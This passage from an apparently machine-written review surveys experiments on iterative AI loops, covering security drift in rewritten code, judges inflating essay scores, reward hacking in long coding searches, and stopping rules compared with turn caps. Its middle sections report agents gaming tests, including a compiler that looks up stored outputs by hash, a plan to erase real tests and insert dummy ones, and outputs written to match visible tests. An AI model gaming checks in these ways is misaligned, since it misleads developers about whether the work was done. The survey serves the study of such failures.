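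In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) came close to repeating the original design on a larger scale, running 96 chains of ten rounds with GPT-4o. In 43.7% of the chains, the final code had more vulnerabilities than the starting code. With explicit instructions to harden security, the figure was still 28.6%. They report that the problem is prevalent across the three models they tested. However, the measure treats a chain that gained one minor flaw the same as a chain that gained ten.

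Chen and colleagues then tried running a static analyser after every round and rejecting any change that added a vulnerability. They also tracked damage that such tools overlook, such as a deleted input check or weaker error handling. This hidden damage affected 12.5% of chains without the analyser and 20.8% with it. They explain that an analyser looks for known bad patterns, and a missing check often leaves none. If the model tries again after each rejection, the filter may also let through more edits whose damage it can't detect.

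Their fuller method worked much better, reducing hidden damage to 2.1% of chains without any cap below ten rounds. Before each round, a program lists the protections in the code, such as functions that validate input or check permissions. A new version must keep those protections, pass the functional tests, add no vulnerabilities that the analyser can find and stay within a limit on how much the code's length changes. If repeated attempts fail, the scaffold keeps the previous version and moves on to the next task. Chen and colleagues also report that the analyser's count never rose from one round to the next, but the method guarantees this by rejecting any version that would raise it. Some of the rejected edits may have been useful and harmless.

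GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones probably introduce fewer vulnerabilities per round. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found that newer models write safer code. But every model family still produces code that passes functional tests and fails security tests, and the newest proprietary models have become worse on memory and integer weaknesses. Memory flaws were the largest group when Shukla and colleagues asked for faster code, so it would be good to repeat that series of requests with current models.

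### When the judge remembers the earlier drafts

The essay experiment by Pan and colleagues did have a score to raise. Its exact results are now mostly of historical interest because it used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but unlike the code experiments, it varied how much of the loop's history each model received.

The researchers started with 23 personal essays written for college applications. In each of the five rounds, the judge model scored the current draft from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality, and then an author model rewrote it. The judge and the author were always the same model with different instructions. Three people scored each draft on the same rubric, and nobody rated two drafts from the same series of revisions.

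With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores stalled and then fell in the last round. Grammar kept improving according to both sets of scores. Human scores for the other qualities stopped improving after one round or fell in the last few. A cap of one round would have kept most of what the human raters valued. With GPT-4, the judge also scored the middle drafts too high, but human scores rose in the later rounds, so the same cap would have prevented real improvement.

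Pan and colleagues then let the judge and the author each see either one or three previous rounds. With GPT-3.5, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores depended on whether both saw the same number of rounds.

| | Author sees 1 round | Author sees 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge sees 1 round** | Gap | No significant gap |
| **Judge sees 3 rounds** | No significant gap | Larger gap |

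The amount of history alone can't explain this pattern. When one model received three rounds of history and the other received one, the total was higher than when both received one, yet the gap was no longer significant.

Pan and colleagues also had the same model score each draft without any history and without passing the scores to the author. Those scores stayed close to the human ones. The researchers suggest that the judge and the author err together because they are the same model and share its blind spots. That can't be the whole explanation, since the judge without history had the same blind spots. The shared conversation seems to have caused much of the error.

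A developer could therefore score every draft in a fresh conversation without reducing the number of rounds. The evidence is promising but limited. Each setting had only 23 essays, so a real gap might not have reached statistical significance. The author also never received scores from the judge without history, so the experiment can't show whether it would have learned to tailor its essays to that judge too.

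A fresh judge can also be wrong from the start, and clearing its history would not fix that. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

### Vague and specific requests

In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) had four models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-3.5, answer problems and then rewrite each answer eleven times. Each model got 50 problems in scientific ideas, 50 in coding and 50 in mathematics. The prompt for each rewrite contained only the model's previous answer and a short instruction, not the original problem. Some instructions were vague, such as "improve it", and others named a goal, such as speed or novelty.

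The paper concludes that vague requests often stall or reduce correctness, while specific ones reliably improve the quality they name. The detailed results are less favourable to specific requests. To measure drift, the researchers converted each answer to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with the first answer:

drift = 1 − cosine similarity between the current answer and the first

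The largest drift in the ideas task came from a specific request for more novel and surprising ideas. One Claude chain began with swarms of small sensors that would map ocean currents. By the third version, it involved quantum-entangled organisms, and its feasibility score had dropped from 5 out of 10 to 1. The last version described the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography. The originality score rose from 6 to 9, so the model had followed the instruction. When asked for practical ideas instead, Claude reached near-perfect scores for feasibility and clarity by the eighth version.

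Specific requests didn't preserve correctness in coding either. In the chains that asked for speed, 90% of Claude's original solutions passed the tests, but the stronger models' pass rates then fell quickly, often to near zero by the fourth version. Naming a goal did limit how much the code grew. Claude's code ended up about 44 times its original length after repeated requests to "make it better" or "refine it", compared with about 14 times after requests for speed and 10 times after requests for readability.

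This collapse probably overstates the danger for agents in practical use, most of which keep the task in their context and can run at least some tests. A rewrite can fail a test because it renames a function or changes the output format, and a model that no longer has the problem statement lacks the information to recognize such changes as errors.

In mathematics, average accuracy rose over the twelve versions from 32.4% to 45.2% for Claude and from 6.9% to 40.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. Asking the model to explain each step in more detail worked best, and most new correct solutions appeared in versions 8 to 12, so a cap of three would have lost most of this gain. But in one chain that used the vague request, Claude found the right answer in the third version, kept it through the sixth, then switched to a wrong answer and never went back.

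### Ten rounds behind a gate

*SYNACT* (Liu, Li and Klinkner, 2026) reported little sign of drift over ten iterations. In each iteration, an agent makes eight attempts at each of up to 50 training tasks. The method picks out decisions where different choices led to different results. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, studies these decisions and writes or revises a rule of two to four lines for the agent. The researchers tested the rule after every iteration with four models on four kinds of task: database queries, shell commands, a crafting game and simulated customer service.

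Only one of the 160 test results fell below the unaided agent's accuracy, by 0.2 percentage points. This is weaker evidence against drift than it sounds, because the test makes such a fall almost impossible. The agent first attempts each task without the rule, and a success counts immediately. After a failure, another model call checks whether the rule applies, and if so the agent tries again. The rule can therefore only add successes. The one lower score came from comparing a single result with a baseline averaged over several runs.

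Comparing later rules with earlier ones is a better test. Accuracy was higher after the tenth iteration than after the first in nine of the sixteen combinations of model and task, lower in six and unchanged in one. All but two of the differences were within the range of noise. The exceptions were Qwen3 32B, which rose from 58.0% to 67.2% on the crafting game, and Gemma 12B, which fell from 35.8% to 25.0% on the set of 40 shell tasks. Ministral 3B peaked at 25.8% on the shell tasks at the fifth iteration and fell to 13.3% by the tenth. Some rules may therefore have become worse, but there was no general decline.

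The gate seems to have prevented much of the harm. When Liu and colleagues applied a rule to every attempt in the database task, it turned 32 to 36 successes into failures, compared with none when they used the gate. The gate depends on a reliable check of success, which these benchmarks have but many real tasks lack. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it can't show whether the agents caused more side effects.

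Most of the benefit came from the first iteration. The average gain was 8.3 percentage points after one iteration and 11.7 at the best iteration for each combination. The researchers picked the best iteration using the test results, which makes later rounds look more useful than they would be to a developer who had to choose the number of iterations in advance.

Other loops also level off without an obvious decline. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026), models worked through fifty rounds on competition mathematics. On one set of problems, the average gain was 16.7% in the first 20 rounds and 2.2% in the next 30. In *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.5 fitted equations to the behaviour of body tissue. Accuracy rose with each refinement on the skin data but stopped improving after the first on the brain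 data. A plateau like this is a reason to stop and save money, but it provides little evidence about harm.

*Reflective Reasoning for SQL Generation* (2026) found that when models wrote database queries, three or four rounds captured most of the gain. Further rounds helped strong models little and could make weaker ones less accurate.

### What makes harm grow

A wrong reward can cause harm within a few rounds. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics using its own verdicts as the reward. The share of answers it judged correct rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while its real accuracy stayed near 20%. Over five iterations of training, the judge's pass rate held near 90% and accuracy did not improve. With the same algorithm and data but a reward for matching the correct answer, accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the judge's scores barely moved. This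 loop changed the model's weights, so it isn't in-context reward hacking, but the comparison isolates the effect of the reward, which the essay experiment did not. Stopping after fewer iterations would not have made the judge's verdicts trustworthy.

When harm does build up, it seems to depend on how much each round changes and whether anything checks the change. *Detect--Repair--Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) studied loops that find a vulnerability, repair it and test the result. Later rounds could correct earlier mistakes when the guidance was specific and the repair stayed within one file, but they often dealt with the side effects of previous repairs when the guidance was vague or the repair spread across several files.

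This fits the code-security results. Shukla's chains made open-ended changes to code that had little room to become safer, and each round built on the last without any check. Chen and colleagues also ran ten rounds but rejected versions that lost a protection, and far fewer of their chains suffered hidden damage. The number of rounds still matters when nothing checks the changes, because each round can introduce a flaw that later rounds inherit. But limiting rounds is a poor substitute for checking changes, because even the first round can remove a bounds check, and a limit could stop an agent that would have solved a mathematics problem in the tenth.

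None of these experiments on code, essays or mathematics measures harm to people outside the loop. Alexander Pan and colleagues' study of toxic tweets came closer, but it used simulated humans. A vulnerability count describes the latest version of the code, so a later round can lower it, but harm to readers accumulates. If an agent publishes one false claim in every round, the count per round stays flat, but after ten rounds readers have seen ten false claims.

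## Long coding runs checked against hidden tests

Most of the loops described so far ran for about ten rounds, but an outer loop around a coding agent can run for a hundred search steps. Because a program can test every version of the code, researchers can compare the proxy with the true objective over a long run. The agent and the search use only the visible scores, and the researchers use hidden tests to check whether the agent did the task.

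### Kernels that are faster only in the visible test

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) used this design before *SpecBench*. In 43 tasks from KernelBench, the agent rewrote a GPU kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a graphics processor. The proxy was the kernel's speed on its own, and the true objective was how fast a complete model trained with the new kernel. The study also used ten contest problems from ALE-Bench, in areas such as scheduling and packing, where the visible score came from a few test instances and the hidden score from the full set.

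Three models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) worked on the tasks for 100 search steps per run. The researchers labelled a run as reward hacking if the proxy improved but the true objective did not. This happened in 73.8% of the KernelBench runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs. These totals include runs in which the agent reviewed its own work, either at random or after jumps in score. Without self-review, the rates were 78.5% for KernelBench and 44.1% for ALE-Bench.

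Like the reward-hacking gap, this label covers more than cheating. It applies when an agent specialises a kernel for the data shapes in the visible test, when a kernel fails in training, and when an agent legitimately speeds up an operation that takes too little of the training time to matter. The rates therefore show only how often a visible gain did not carry over to training.

On KernelBench, the rate rose from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. It is unclear exactly what these figures measure, which weakens their support for a cap. The abstract describes them as the percentage of reward hacking, while the results section describes them as the gap between the share of tasks that succeed on the proxy and the share that succeed on the true objective. The two measures are equal only if every task that succeeds on the true objective also succeeds on the proxy. The final 57.8% is also well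 below the overall rate of 73.8%, although every run lasted 100 steps, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The hacking rate can rise during a search even if later gains are as trustworthy as early ones, because a run can't count as hacking until its proxy improves, and more runs reach that point as the search continues. If three-quarters of proxy gains were false at every stage, and 35% of tasks had a proxy gain at step 10 and 77% at step 100, the hacking rate would rise from 26% to 58%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that early steps capture most of the legitimate gains and that later steps increasingly select exploits. They may be right, but a rise from 26% to 58% fits either explanation. To judge a cap of ten steps, a developer would also need to know how many of the real speedups came after step 10.

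### The gap over a longer search

*SpecBench* applies the same idea to whole programs. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Zhao and colleagues paired three coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode) with three search strategies, in about 2,000 runs.

| Strategy | How it searches | Typical gap over the search |
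|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Branches out, usually from the version with the highest visible score | Rises after longer search |
| Linear | Always revises the latest version and returns the last one | Rises after longer search |
| Autoresearch | Follows one chain and keeps the version with the best visible score | Flatter, but above zero |

The typical gap here is the average of the middle half of the runs, so a few extreme cases can't distort it. More search never eliminated it. With Codex and Claude Code, it started fairly small and clearly grew in later steps. Zhao and colleagues also tracked the gap's 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed. That figure stayed high throughout and often rose.

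Autoresearch's flatter curve doesn't necessarily mean better code, because the strategy replaces its saved version only when a new one gets a higher visible score. Most runs come close to the maximum, and once a version passes every visible test, no later version can replace it, so the gap stops changing. Autoresearch ended with the largest gap of the three strategies when used with Codex, as AIDE did with OpenCode. Claude Code ended with a gap of roughly 43 to 48 points with all three strategies.

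The reward-hacking gap is also hard to interpret over time, because it can grow while a program improves. A program that doesn't run has a gap of zero, since it fails both sets of tests. Suppose a program passes 30% of the visible tests and 25% of the hidden ones early in the search, then 100% and 60% later. The gap has grown from 5 points to 40, but the program is far more useful. A developer who stopped the search because the gap was growing would have lost most of that improvement. The hidden pass rate is a better guide to when to stop, because it falls only when the program gets worse at the real task.

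A program can pass a higher share of visible tests than hidden ones even if nobody optimised it against the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and that was developed using a different test suite. It passed 97.8% of *SpecBench*'s visible compiler tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all of the gap came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The suite used during development contained only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues treat this as reward hacking in human-guided work, but it could equally be called ordinary incomplete test coverage.

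They also tried to close the gap by adding visible tests that combine several features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the SQL database, but it grew by 25 points for the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. Better feedback helps when the agent could do the work but had no signal that something was missing, and helps much less when the work is too hard for the agent.

### Larger tasks have thinner tests

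The gap grew with the size of the task. For every tenfold increase in lines of code, the gap's 90th percentile rose by about 27 points. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Size was a rough predictor, accounting for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

This finding isn't evidence about long runs, because size here means the length of the reference solution. That length is fixed before the agent starts, so capping the number of search steps would not make a task such as writing an operating-system kernel any smaller.

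The tests also became sparser as the programs grew. The short tasks averaged 53 visible tests for about 5,100 lines of code, and the long ones averaged 54 for about 45,600 lines, or roughly nine times as much code per test. Larger programs also have more features that can fail in combination. Either difference could produce the trend even if the agents behaved the same way on every task.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) has a similar complication. It gave agents chains of two to seven linked subtasks, and exploit rates generally rose with chain length and jumped at five subtasks. The fifth subtask is also the first that the benchmark checks against criteria the agent can't see, so part of the rise comes from what the later subtasks contain.

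### The compiler that looked up its answers

In one *SpecBench* run, Codex had to write a C compiler, and AIDE controlled the search. An early version was a real compiler, but a later one looked up stored answers. Codex had run the visible test programs through GCC, a standard compiler already on the machine, and saved their outputs. The later version identified each input by a hash, a short code computed from the text, and produced assembly code that printed the saved output.

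| Version | Lines | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler | 7,900 | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Lookup table | 2,900 | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

AIDE selected the lookup table because it had the higher visible score.

A cap would have helped only if it had ended the search after the genuine compiler appeared but before the lookup table did. The developer would have had no reason to stop there, because a visible score of 53% looks like unfinished work. A much earlier cap might have ended the search before it produced a useful compiler.

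The search had already found the better program, so the main mistake was choosing by visible score. A few new test programs would have exposed it. If ten new programs were about as hard as the hidden tests, the genuine compiler would pass about four and the lookup table none. If the results are independent, the chance of the genuine compiler failing all ten is 0.57¹⁰, or about 0.4%.

Checking only at the end would still waste some of the search, because AIDE tends to build on the highest-scoring version. Once the lookup table appears, later steps are likely to refine it. To prevent this, the scaffold would have to run the extra tests during the search and use them to decide which versions to keep.

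### Choosing by a different score

Visible scores are still somewhat useful for choosing among attempts. In *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), 14 models made eight attempts at each of 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. For the seven strongest models, picking the best attempt by its hidden score raised the average by 14 to 18 points. An agent that picked by its own development scores would have kept about half of that gain. These visible scores were 18 points too high on average, but they often ranked attempts usefully.

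The possible gain from better selection also depends on the task. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments on machine-learning competitions, making the final choice by test scores instead of validation scores raised agents' medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. This is an upper limit, because in practice developers have to choose without the test scores. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tried more realistic remedies, including a validation set whose answers the agent couldn't see, but had too few results for a firm conclusion.

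A separate set of tests also loses its value if the agent receives the scores and keeps revising. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32. The agent developed its methods on six models and received the validation error for each attempt. Over 34 candidate methods, this error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh, hidden model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. The extra search made the method look nearly perfect in validation but slightly worsened its predictions for the hidden model.

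In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the visible and hidden scores at different levels. An outer loop rewrote the scaffold of a research agent, which could use only the visible score while working on a task. The outer loop compared whole agents on hidden data and kept a rewrite only if the results improved. The researchers then ran some of the agents on 38 combinations of a kernel and a model to train, using the KernelBench design. None of the tasks used for selection involved kernels. The starting agent hacked in 55% of the combinations (about 21) and the final agent in 32% (about 12).

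These agents improved without a tighter limit on their work, which suggests that a better scaffold can do some of what a cap is meant to do. The final scaffold explored more varied approaches, used shorter prompts, and reminded the model that hidden data would decide its score. Srikanth and colleagues didn't test these changes separately, so it's unclear which ones helped, and the reminder alone might explain much of the improvement.

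### When exploits begin

Finding out when an agent started to cheat requires reading the run itself, since a gap between two scores can't show it. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,300 runs on 20 large software projects, such as rewriting Kubernetes, a system for managing servers, in another programming language. The agents had 2 to 10 hours per task.

A judge model read each run's log, submitted files and test results, and rated how suspicious the work was. In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one step towards an exploit, such as probing the hidden tests or drafting a way around them. In 10.2%, or 132 runs, it submitted work containing a deliberate bypass. The benchmark's defences caught all 132, and none earned a reward. The audit can miss exploits that leave no trace, including overfitting to the visible tests, so the true rates may be higher.

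Among the models with 200 runs each, GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. A moderate change in a cap is likely to have a much smaller effect than the choice of model.

Desai and colleagues don't report when exploits usually began, but they identify the step where the exploit began in three runs. These steps are actions within a single run, so they correspond to turns rather than search steps.

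- After about 25 steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro decided that an honest rewrite of Kubernetes was infeasible. It planned a build script that would erase the real tests and insert 3,005 dummy ones, just above the 3,000 passes that the task required.
- At about step 513, GPT-5.5 gave up on implementing parts of a C compiler and began writing outputs to match the visible tests.
- At step 1,505, after substantial honest work on a WebAssembly interpreter, Gemini 3.5 Flash planned a validator that would recognise the invalid programs in the test suite and reject exactly those.

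No sensible step cap would have prevented all three exploits. A cap of 500 would have stopped the second and third, but the median run took 2,347 steps, so it would also have cut most runs to less than a quarter of their length. Stopping the first would have required a cap below 25, which would have made the benchmark pointless.

Attempted exploits also often used fewer tokens than honest runs on the same task, between 5% and 45% as many, so a limit on tokens would tend to cut off honest runs first. GPT-5.5's shorter runs were no safer than its longer ones. Its median run used about 0.4 million tokens in one scaffold and 4.8 million in another, yet reward hacking made up 57% of the failures that Desai and colleagues classified in the first and 24% in the second. The scaffolds differed in other ways too.

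*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) examined a larger collection of 456 runs with human labels and found that exploits typically emerged partway through, after legitimate work. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row, remembering the earlier games, and the researchers deliberately left the solution where a model could find it. Models often needed several games to find it, and after using it once they almost always used it again. If each game counts as a round, an early cap would prevent some hacks, but stopping the run at the first hack would prevent most of the repetition and keep the honest games that came before it.

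### More search can also finish the job

Cole and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much a tight limit could hurt performance. They ran six models with time limits ranging from 1/128 of the full allowance to all of it, or from about four minutes to eight hours for a typical task. Every model's hidden score rose with more time, although visible scores overstated the quality of the work. In a smaller comparison on five tasks, going from half the limit to the full limit raised the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol by 10 points.

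In *SWE-Marathon*, by contrast, the runs that used the most tokens on a task passed slightly less often than those that used the fewest (8.3% against 11.3%). Agents that get stuck tend to run longer, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of a limit than the result from Cole and colleagues, who changed the limit themselves.

Other long searches had mixed results. *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026) tested whether hidden scores rose and then fell, as overfitting would cause, and found that they increased at every stage it checked. On one task they went from 0.05 to 0.47 over five stages. These stages led to agents that the researchers chose to release, so an average search may do worse. In *Agentic Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Density Functionals* (2026), two models each spent 400 iterations looking for formulas used in quantum chemistry. GPT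 5.4 achieved good validation scores, but its hidden scores stayed at or below the starting point. Seed 2.0, which tried more varied formulas, found some that did better on the hidden test than on validation.

*AgentSWE* (2026) has clearer cases of real decline. It asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, using a few visible cases for feedback. Two DeepSeek models sorted tasks by keyword and gave each visible category its own set of instructions. Scores on the visible cases rose by 8.1 and 59.4 points, while scores on the hidden cases fell by about 15 points for both. The developer would have been better off with the original agent, but without hidden scores for the intermediate versions, nobody can tell whether stopping earlier would have helped.

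The claim that harm escalates with rounds is therefore better supported for the worst runs than for typical ones. The worst tenth of runs in *SpecBench* often deteriorated, and a longer search has more chances to find something like the lookup table that a flawed scoring rule would reward. For typical runs, the average gap rose under two strategies, but a rising gap doesn't establish that the software got worse, and in *OWE-Bench* the software kept improving.

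The kind of failure the hidden tests find also matters. Deliberate exploits are rarer in *SpecBench* than programs whose parts don't work together, and they are a minority in *SWE-Marathon* too. Among 526 failed runs that Desai and colleagues classified, 15% involved reward hacking, 42% were broken code and 31% ran out of time. More steps might repair the broken code or let the slow runs finish, but they are unlikely to remove an exploit that already scores almost perfectly on the visible tests. A lower cap would end all of these runs. For coding tasks, using a few hidden tests to decide which version to keep would probably prevent more harm and lose less useful work than lowering the cap.

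## Replayed runs: what caps and early stopping cost

The harm a cap on turns does depends on what the runs it ends would have produced if they had continued. A developer who sets a cap never learns this, because those runs stop at the cap. In *Done, But Still Working*, researchers let coding agents run to the end, then calculated what the agents would have submitted and saved under various stopping rules.

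They call this anytime evaluation. Eight open models produced about 6,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects. The agent changes a project's code, and hidden tests check whether the change resolves the issue. The main model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran in two scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent.

The study counts commands, and one command is roughly one turn. The agent gets feedback when it runs the project's tests. Qwen3.6 did this 4 to 9 times per run in mini-SWE-agent and 12 to 16 times in SWE-agent, so a run of 50 or 90 turns contains far fewer feedback rounds than turns.

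### How the replay works

For each recorded run, the researchers:

1. Restore the project to its state before the agent started.
2. Execute the recorded commands in order, without calling the model, and save the patch (all the agent's changes to the code so far) after each one.
3. Run the hidden tests on every distinct patch.
4. Add up the cost of the model calls made up to each command.

The cost is a weighted count of tokens:

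cost = new input + 0.1 × cached input + 4 × output

Cached input is text the server already processed in an earlier call of the same run, so it is cheaper. An invented run illustrates the result.

| Command | What happened | Hidden tests | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Agent finishes patch A | Pass | 30% |
| 20 | Agent's own tests pass | Pass | 40% |
| 26 | Agent's own tests pass again on patch A | Pass | 55% |
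| 40 | Agent changes the code to patch B | Fail | 85% |
| 48 | Agent submits patch B | Fail | 100% |

Stopping at the first passing test would have solved this task for 40% of the cost, and stopping at the second for 55%, whereas running to the end failed.

This calculation is exact only if the rule does not change the agent's earlier behaviour. Suppose a scaffold silently ends the run after command 26. Until then, the agent receives the same inputs as it would without the rule, so its first 26 commands follow the same distribution. The rule can therefore be applied to a recorded run by discarding everything after command 26. The same holds for a rule that picks an earlier patch from the run.

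A new prompt, a fine-tuned model, a question to the agent or a message such as "ten turns remain" breaks this condition and requires new runs. The rule must also use only what has happened so far. "Stop just before the change that breaks the patch" can be calculated from a recording, but no scaffold could follow it during a live run.

The replay also has to reproduce the original run. The final patches matched in 4,009 of 4,012 runs, but some intermediate patches or test results may still have differed.

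When the conditions hold, replay measures a rule's effect much more precisely than running the agent once with the rule and once without. Separate runs of the same task can differ by luck, while a run and its shortened version are identical until the stop. For Qwen3.6 in mini-SWE-agent, detecting a 2-point change in the share of tasks solved would take 56 tasks with replay and about 1,200 with separate runs.

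### Stopping when the tests pass

Coding agents often keep working after their own tests pass. In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.6 ran 18 more commands after its first passing test, and these accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs. Most of the commands ran more tests, wrote new test scripts or cleaned up. In at least 80% of those runs, Qwen3.6 then submitted the patch it already had.

Stopping the first time the tests passed saved 24% to 31% of the cost but reduced the share of tasks solved by up to 3.9 percentage points. A stricter rule stops a run only after the tests have passed twice on the same patch. In a replication on 386 new runs, this rule saved 23% of the cost and reduced the share of tasks solved by 1.0 percentage point.

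The researchers had decided in advance to call the rule non-inferior, or not meaningfully worse, only if the 95% confidence interval ruled out a loss of more than 2 points. The interval included larger losses, so the rule did not meet that standard. The saving is well supported, but the true loss could be more than twice the estimate.

An earlier version of the analysis passed this test. It left out changes that the agent had staged (marked for inclusion in the next saved version), so some finished patches looked empty and counted as failures. Correcting the error raised the score for running to the end, which increased the estimated loss from stopping early from zero to 1.0 point.

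A passing test is also weak evidence that the work is finished. The hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs where a stopping rule fired. Stopping at these false passes usually did not change the outcome, because the agent would not have fixed the patch anyway. In mini-SWE-agent, 25% to 34% of the runs with a passing test had a faulty patch when they passed, but only 2% to 6% went on to reach a correct one.

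The researchers calculated how much an ideal rule that reads the hidden tests could save. For Qwen3.6 in mini-SWE-agent, it would save at most 25% if it could stop only at passing tests or at the end of the run, and never lost a solved task. The twice-passed rule achieves roughly 70% of that saving. An ideal rule that could stop after any command would save 75%. About half of that saving comes from stopping as soon as the patch is correct, often before any test has passed, and the other half comes from abandoning the 30% of runs that never succeed.

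A stricter guarantee against loss also greatly reduces the benefit of early stopping. The researchers used a statistical procedure to choose how many passes to wait for, so that stopping would lose a success in at most 2% of runs. It chose four passes, which saved only 4% on new tasks in mini-SWE-agent, compared with about 20% for two passes. The theoretical stopping rule also gave up 10% to 44% of true reward on average to make sure that reward never fell.

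### Where the loss comes from

A stopping rule can change the result of a run only if it fires and the agent would later have changed the patch. Let Q be 1 if a patch passes the hidden tests and 0 if it fails. For a single run, the effect of stopping is

Q(patch at the stop) − Q(final patch)

This is zero if the rule never fires or if the two patches are the same. The average effect over all runs therefore depends on three quantities:

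- r is the share of runs in which the rule fires.
- u is the share of those runs in which the final patch differs from the patch at the stop.
- δ is the average of Q(final patch) − Q(patch at the stop) in the runs where it differs. It equals the share of patches that later work repairs minus the share that it breaks.

Multiplying them gives the change in the share of tasks solved:

ΔQ = −r · u · δ

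For example, if r = 0.8, u = 0.4 and δ = 0.09, the rule fires in 800 of 1,000 runs, and the agent would later have changed the patch in 320 of those. These changes would have repaired about 29 more patches than they broke, so stopping early loses about 29 solved tasks, and ΔQ is about −2.9 percentage points.

The measured values for the twice-passed rule in SWE-agent are close to these. The rule fired in 88% of runs, the patch later changed in 40% of those, and δ was 0.08, which gives a loss of 2.8 points. In mini-SWE-agent, the later changes were about as useful, with a δ of 0.07, but the patch changed in only 10% of the stopped runs, and the loss was 0.3 points across all runs. SWE-agent, which also asks the agent to review its work before submitting, led to more of these changes.

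The rule also saved more in SWE-agent, 54% of the cost. Whether that is worth 2.8 points depends on the value of a solved task. Waiting for one more pass is worthwhile if a solved task is worth more than

extra cost per run ÷ extra share of tasks solved

In SWE-agent, each additional pass up to the fourth solved another 0.6% to 2.6% of tasks, and each task gained cost the equivalent of 0.8 to 8.4 million new input tokens. On 178 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, waiting beyond the first pass changed the share solved by at most 0.1 percentage points per pass, so it was rarely worth the cost.

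With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, δ was −0.18. The model's later changes broke more patches than they repaired, and the twice-passed rule raised the share of tasks solved by 0.9 points while saving 13.5% of the cost. Supporters of early stopping have this kind of case in mind, where an agent damages its best work by continuing. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the exception among the models that often saw their tests pass.

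Four other models (Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.7-Flash and two versions of Gemma-4) rarely got a passing result from the project's tests, so the rule almost never stopped them. Qwen3-Coder checked its work with its own scripts. When the researchers counted a script that ran without an error as a pass, stopping at the first pass lowered Qwen3.6's score by 8.7 points.

A developer can measure r and u from ordinary runs without hidden tests. Since δ can't exceed 1, the loss can't exceed r · u. If a rule fires in half of the runs and the patch later changes in 10% of those, the loss is at most 5 percentage points. A more precise estimate requires hidden tests on the same kind of agent, because δ can change sign from one model to another.

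### Turn caps on the same runs

Gao and Peng's *More with less* (2026) studied how turn limits for coding agents trade cost against the share of tasks solved. *Done, But Still Working* describes their fixed cap as the 75th percentile of an agent's unrestricted run lengths. The table compares this cap with the twice-passed rule on five sets of Qwen3.6 runs in mini-SWE-agent.

| Rule | Cost saved | Change in tasks solved |
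|---|---|---|
| Cap, unfinished work discarded | 13% to 21% | −8 to −16 points |
| Cap, current patch submitted | 13% to 21% | down to −4.3 points |
| Tests passed twice on one patch | 18% to 23% | −1.0 to −1.7 points |

The last row comes from new runs on new tasks and uses the corrected scoring. The cap results use the older scoring, which sometimes counted a finished patch as empty, so they may understate how many solved tasks the cap loses. Even so, the cap saved no more than the twice-passed rule and lost more solved tasks.

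By definition, about a quarter of runs reach this cap. Discarding their work loses 8 to 16 points, so between a third and two-thirds of them would have solved their task without the cap. Submitting their patches loses at most 4.3 points, so on balance no more than about one in six needed the extra turns. Most of the long runs that ended in success already had a working patch at the cap.

These figures cover only one model and one way of setting the limit, so they don't disprove the claim that a cap can save money with little loss in performance.

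Gao and Peng's dynamic variant grants extra turns when a run needs them. Replaying old runs can't measure its effect, because the scaffold also tells the agent about the extension, which may change what the agent does. If the scaffold instead extended the limit without telling the agent, for example when the agent's own tests had started to pass, this would be an ordinary stopping rule with a later stop, and replay could measure its effect exactly. Comparing that result with new runs that include the message would separate the value of the extra turns from the effect of announcing them.

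### Which runs reach the cap

The same cap can be loose for one model and tight for another. NS, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Scrouting*, tested three models on 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. Each attempt was limited to 50 model calls and $2, and the agent didn't know about either limit. At the cap, the scaffold submitted the current patch.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
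|---|---|---|---|
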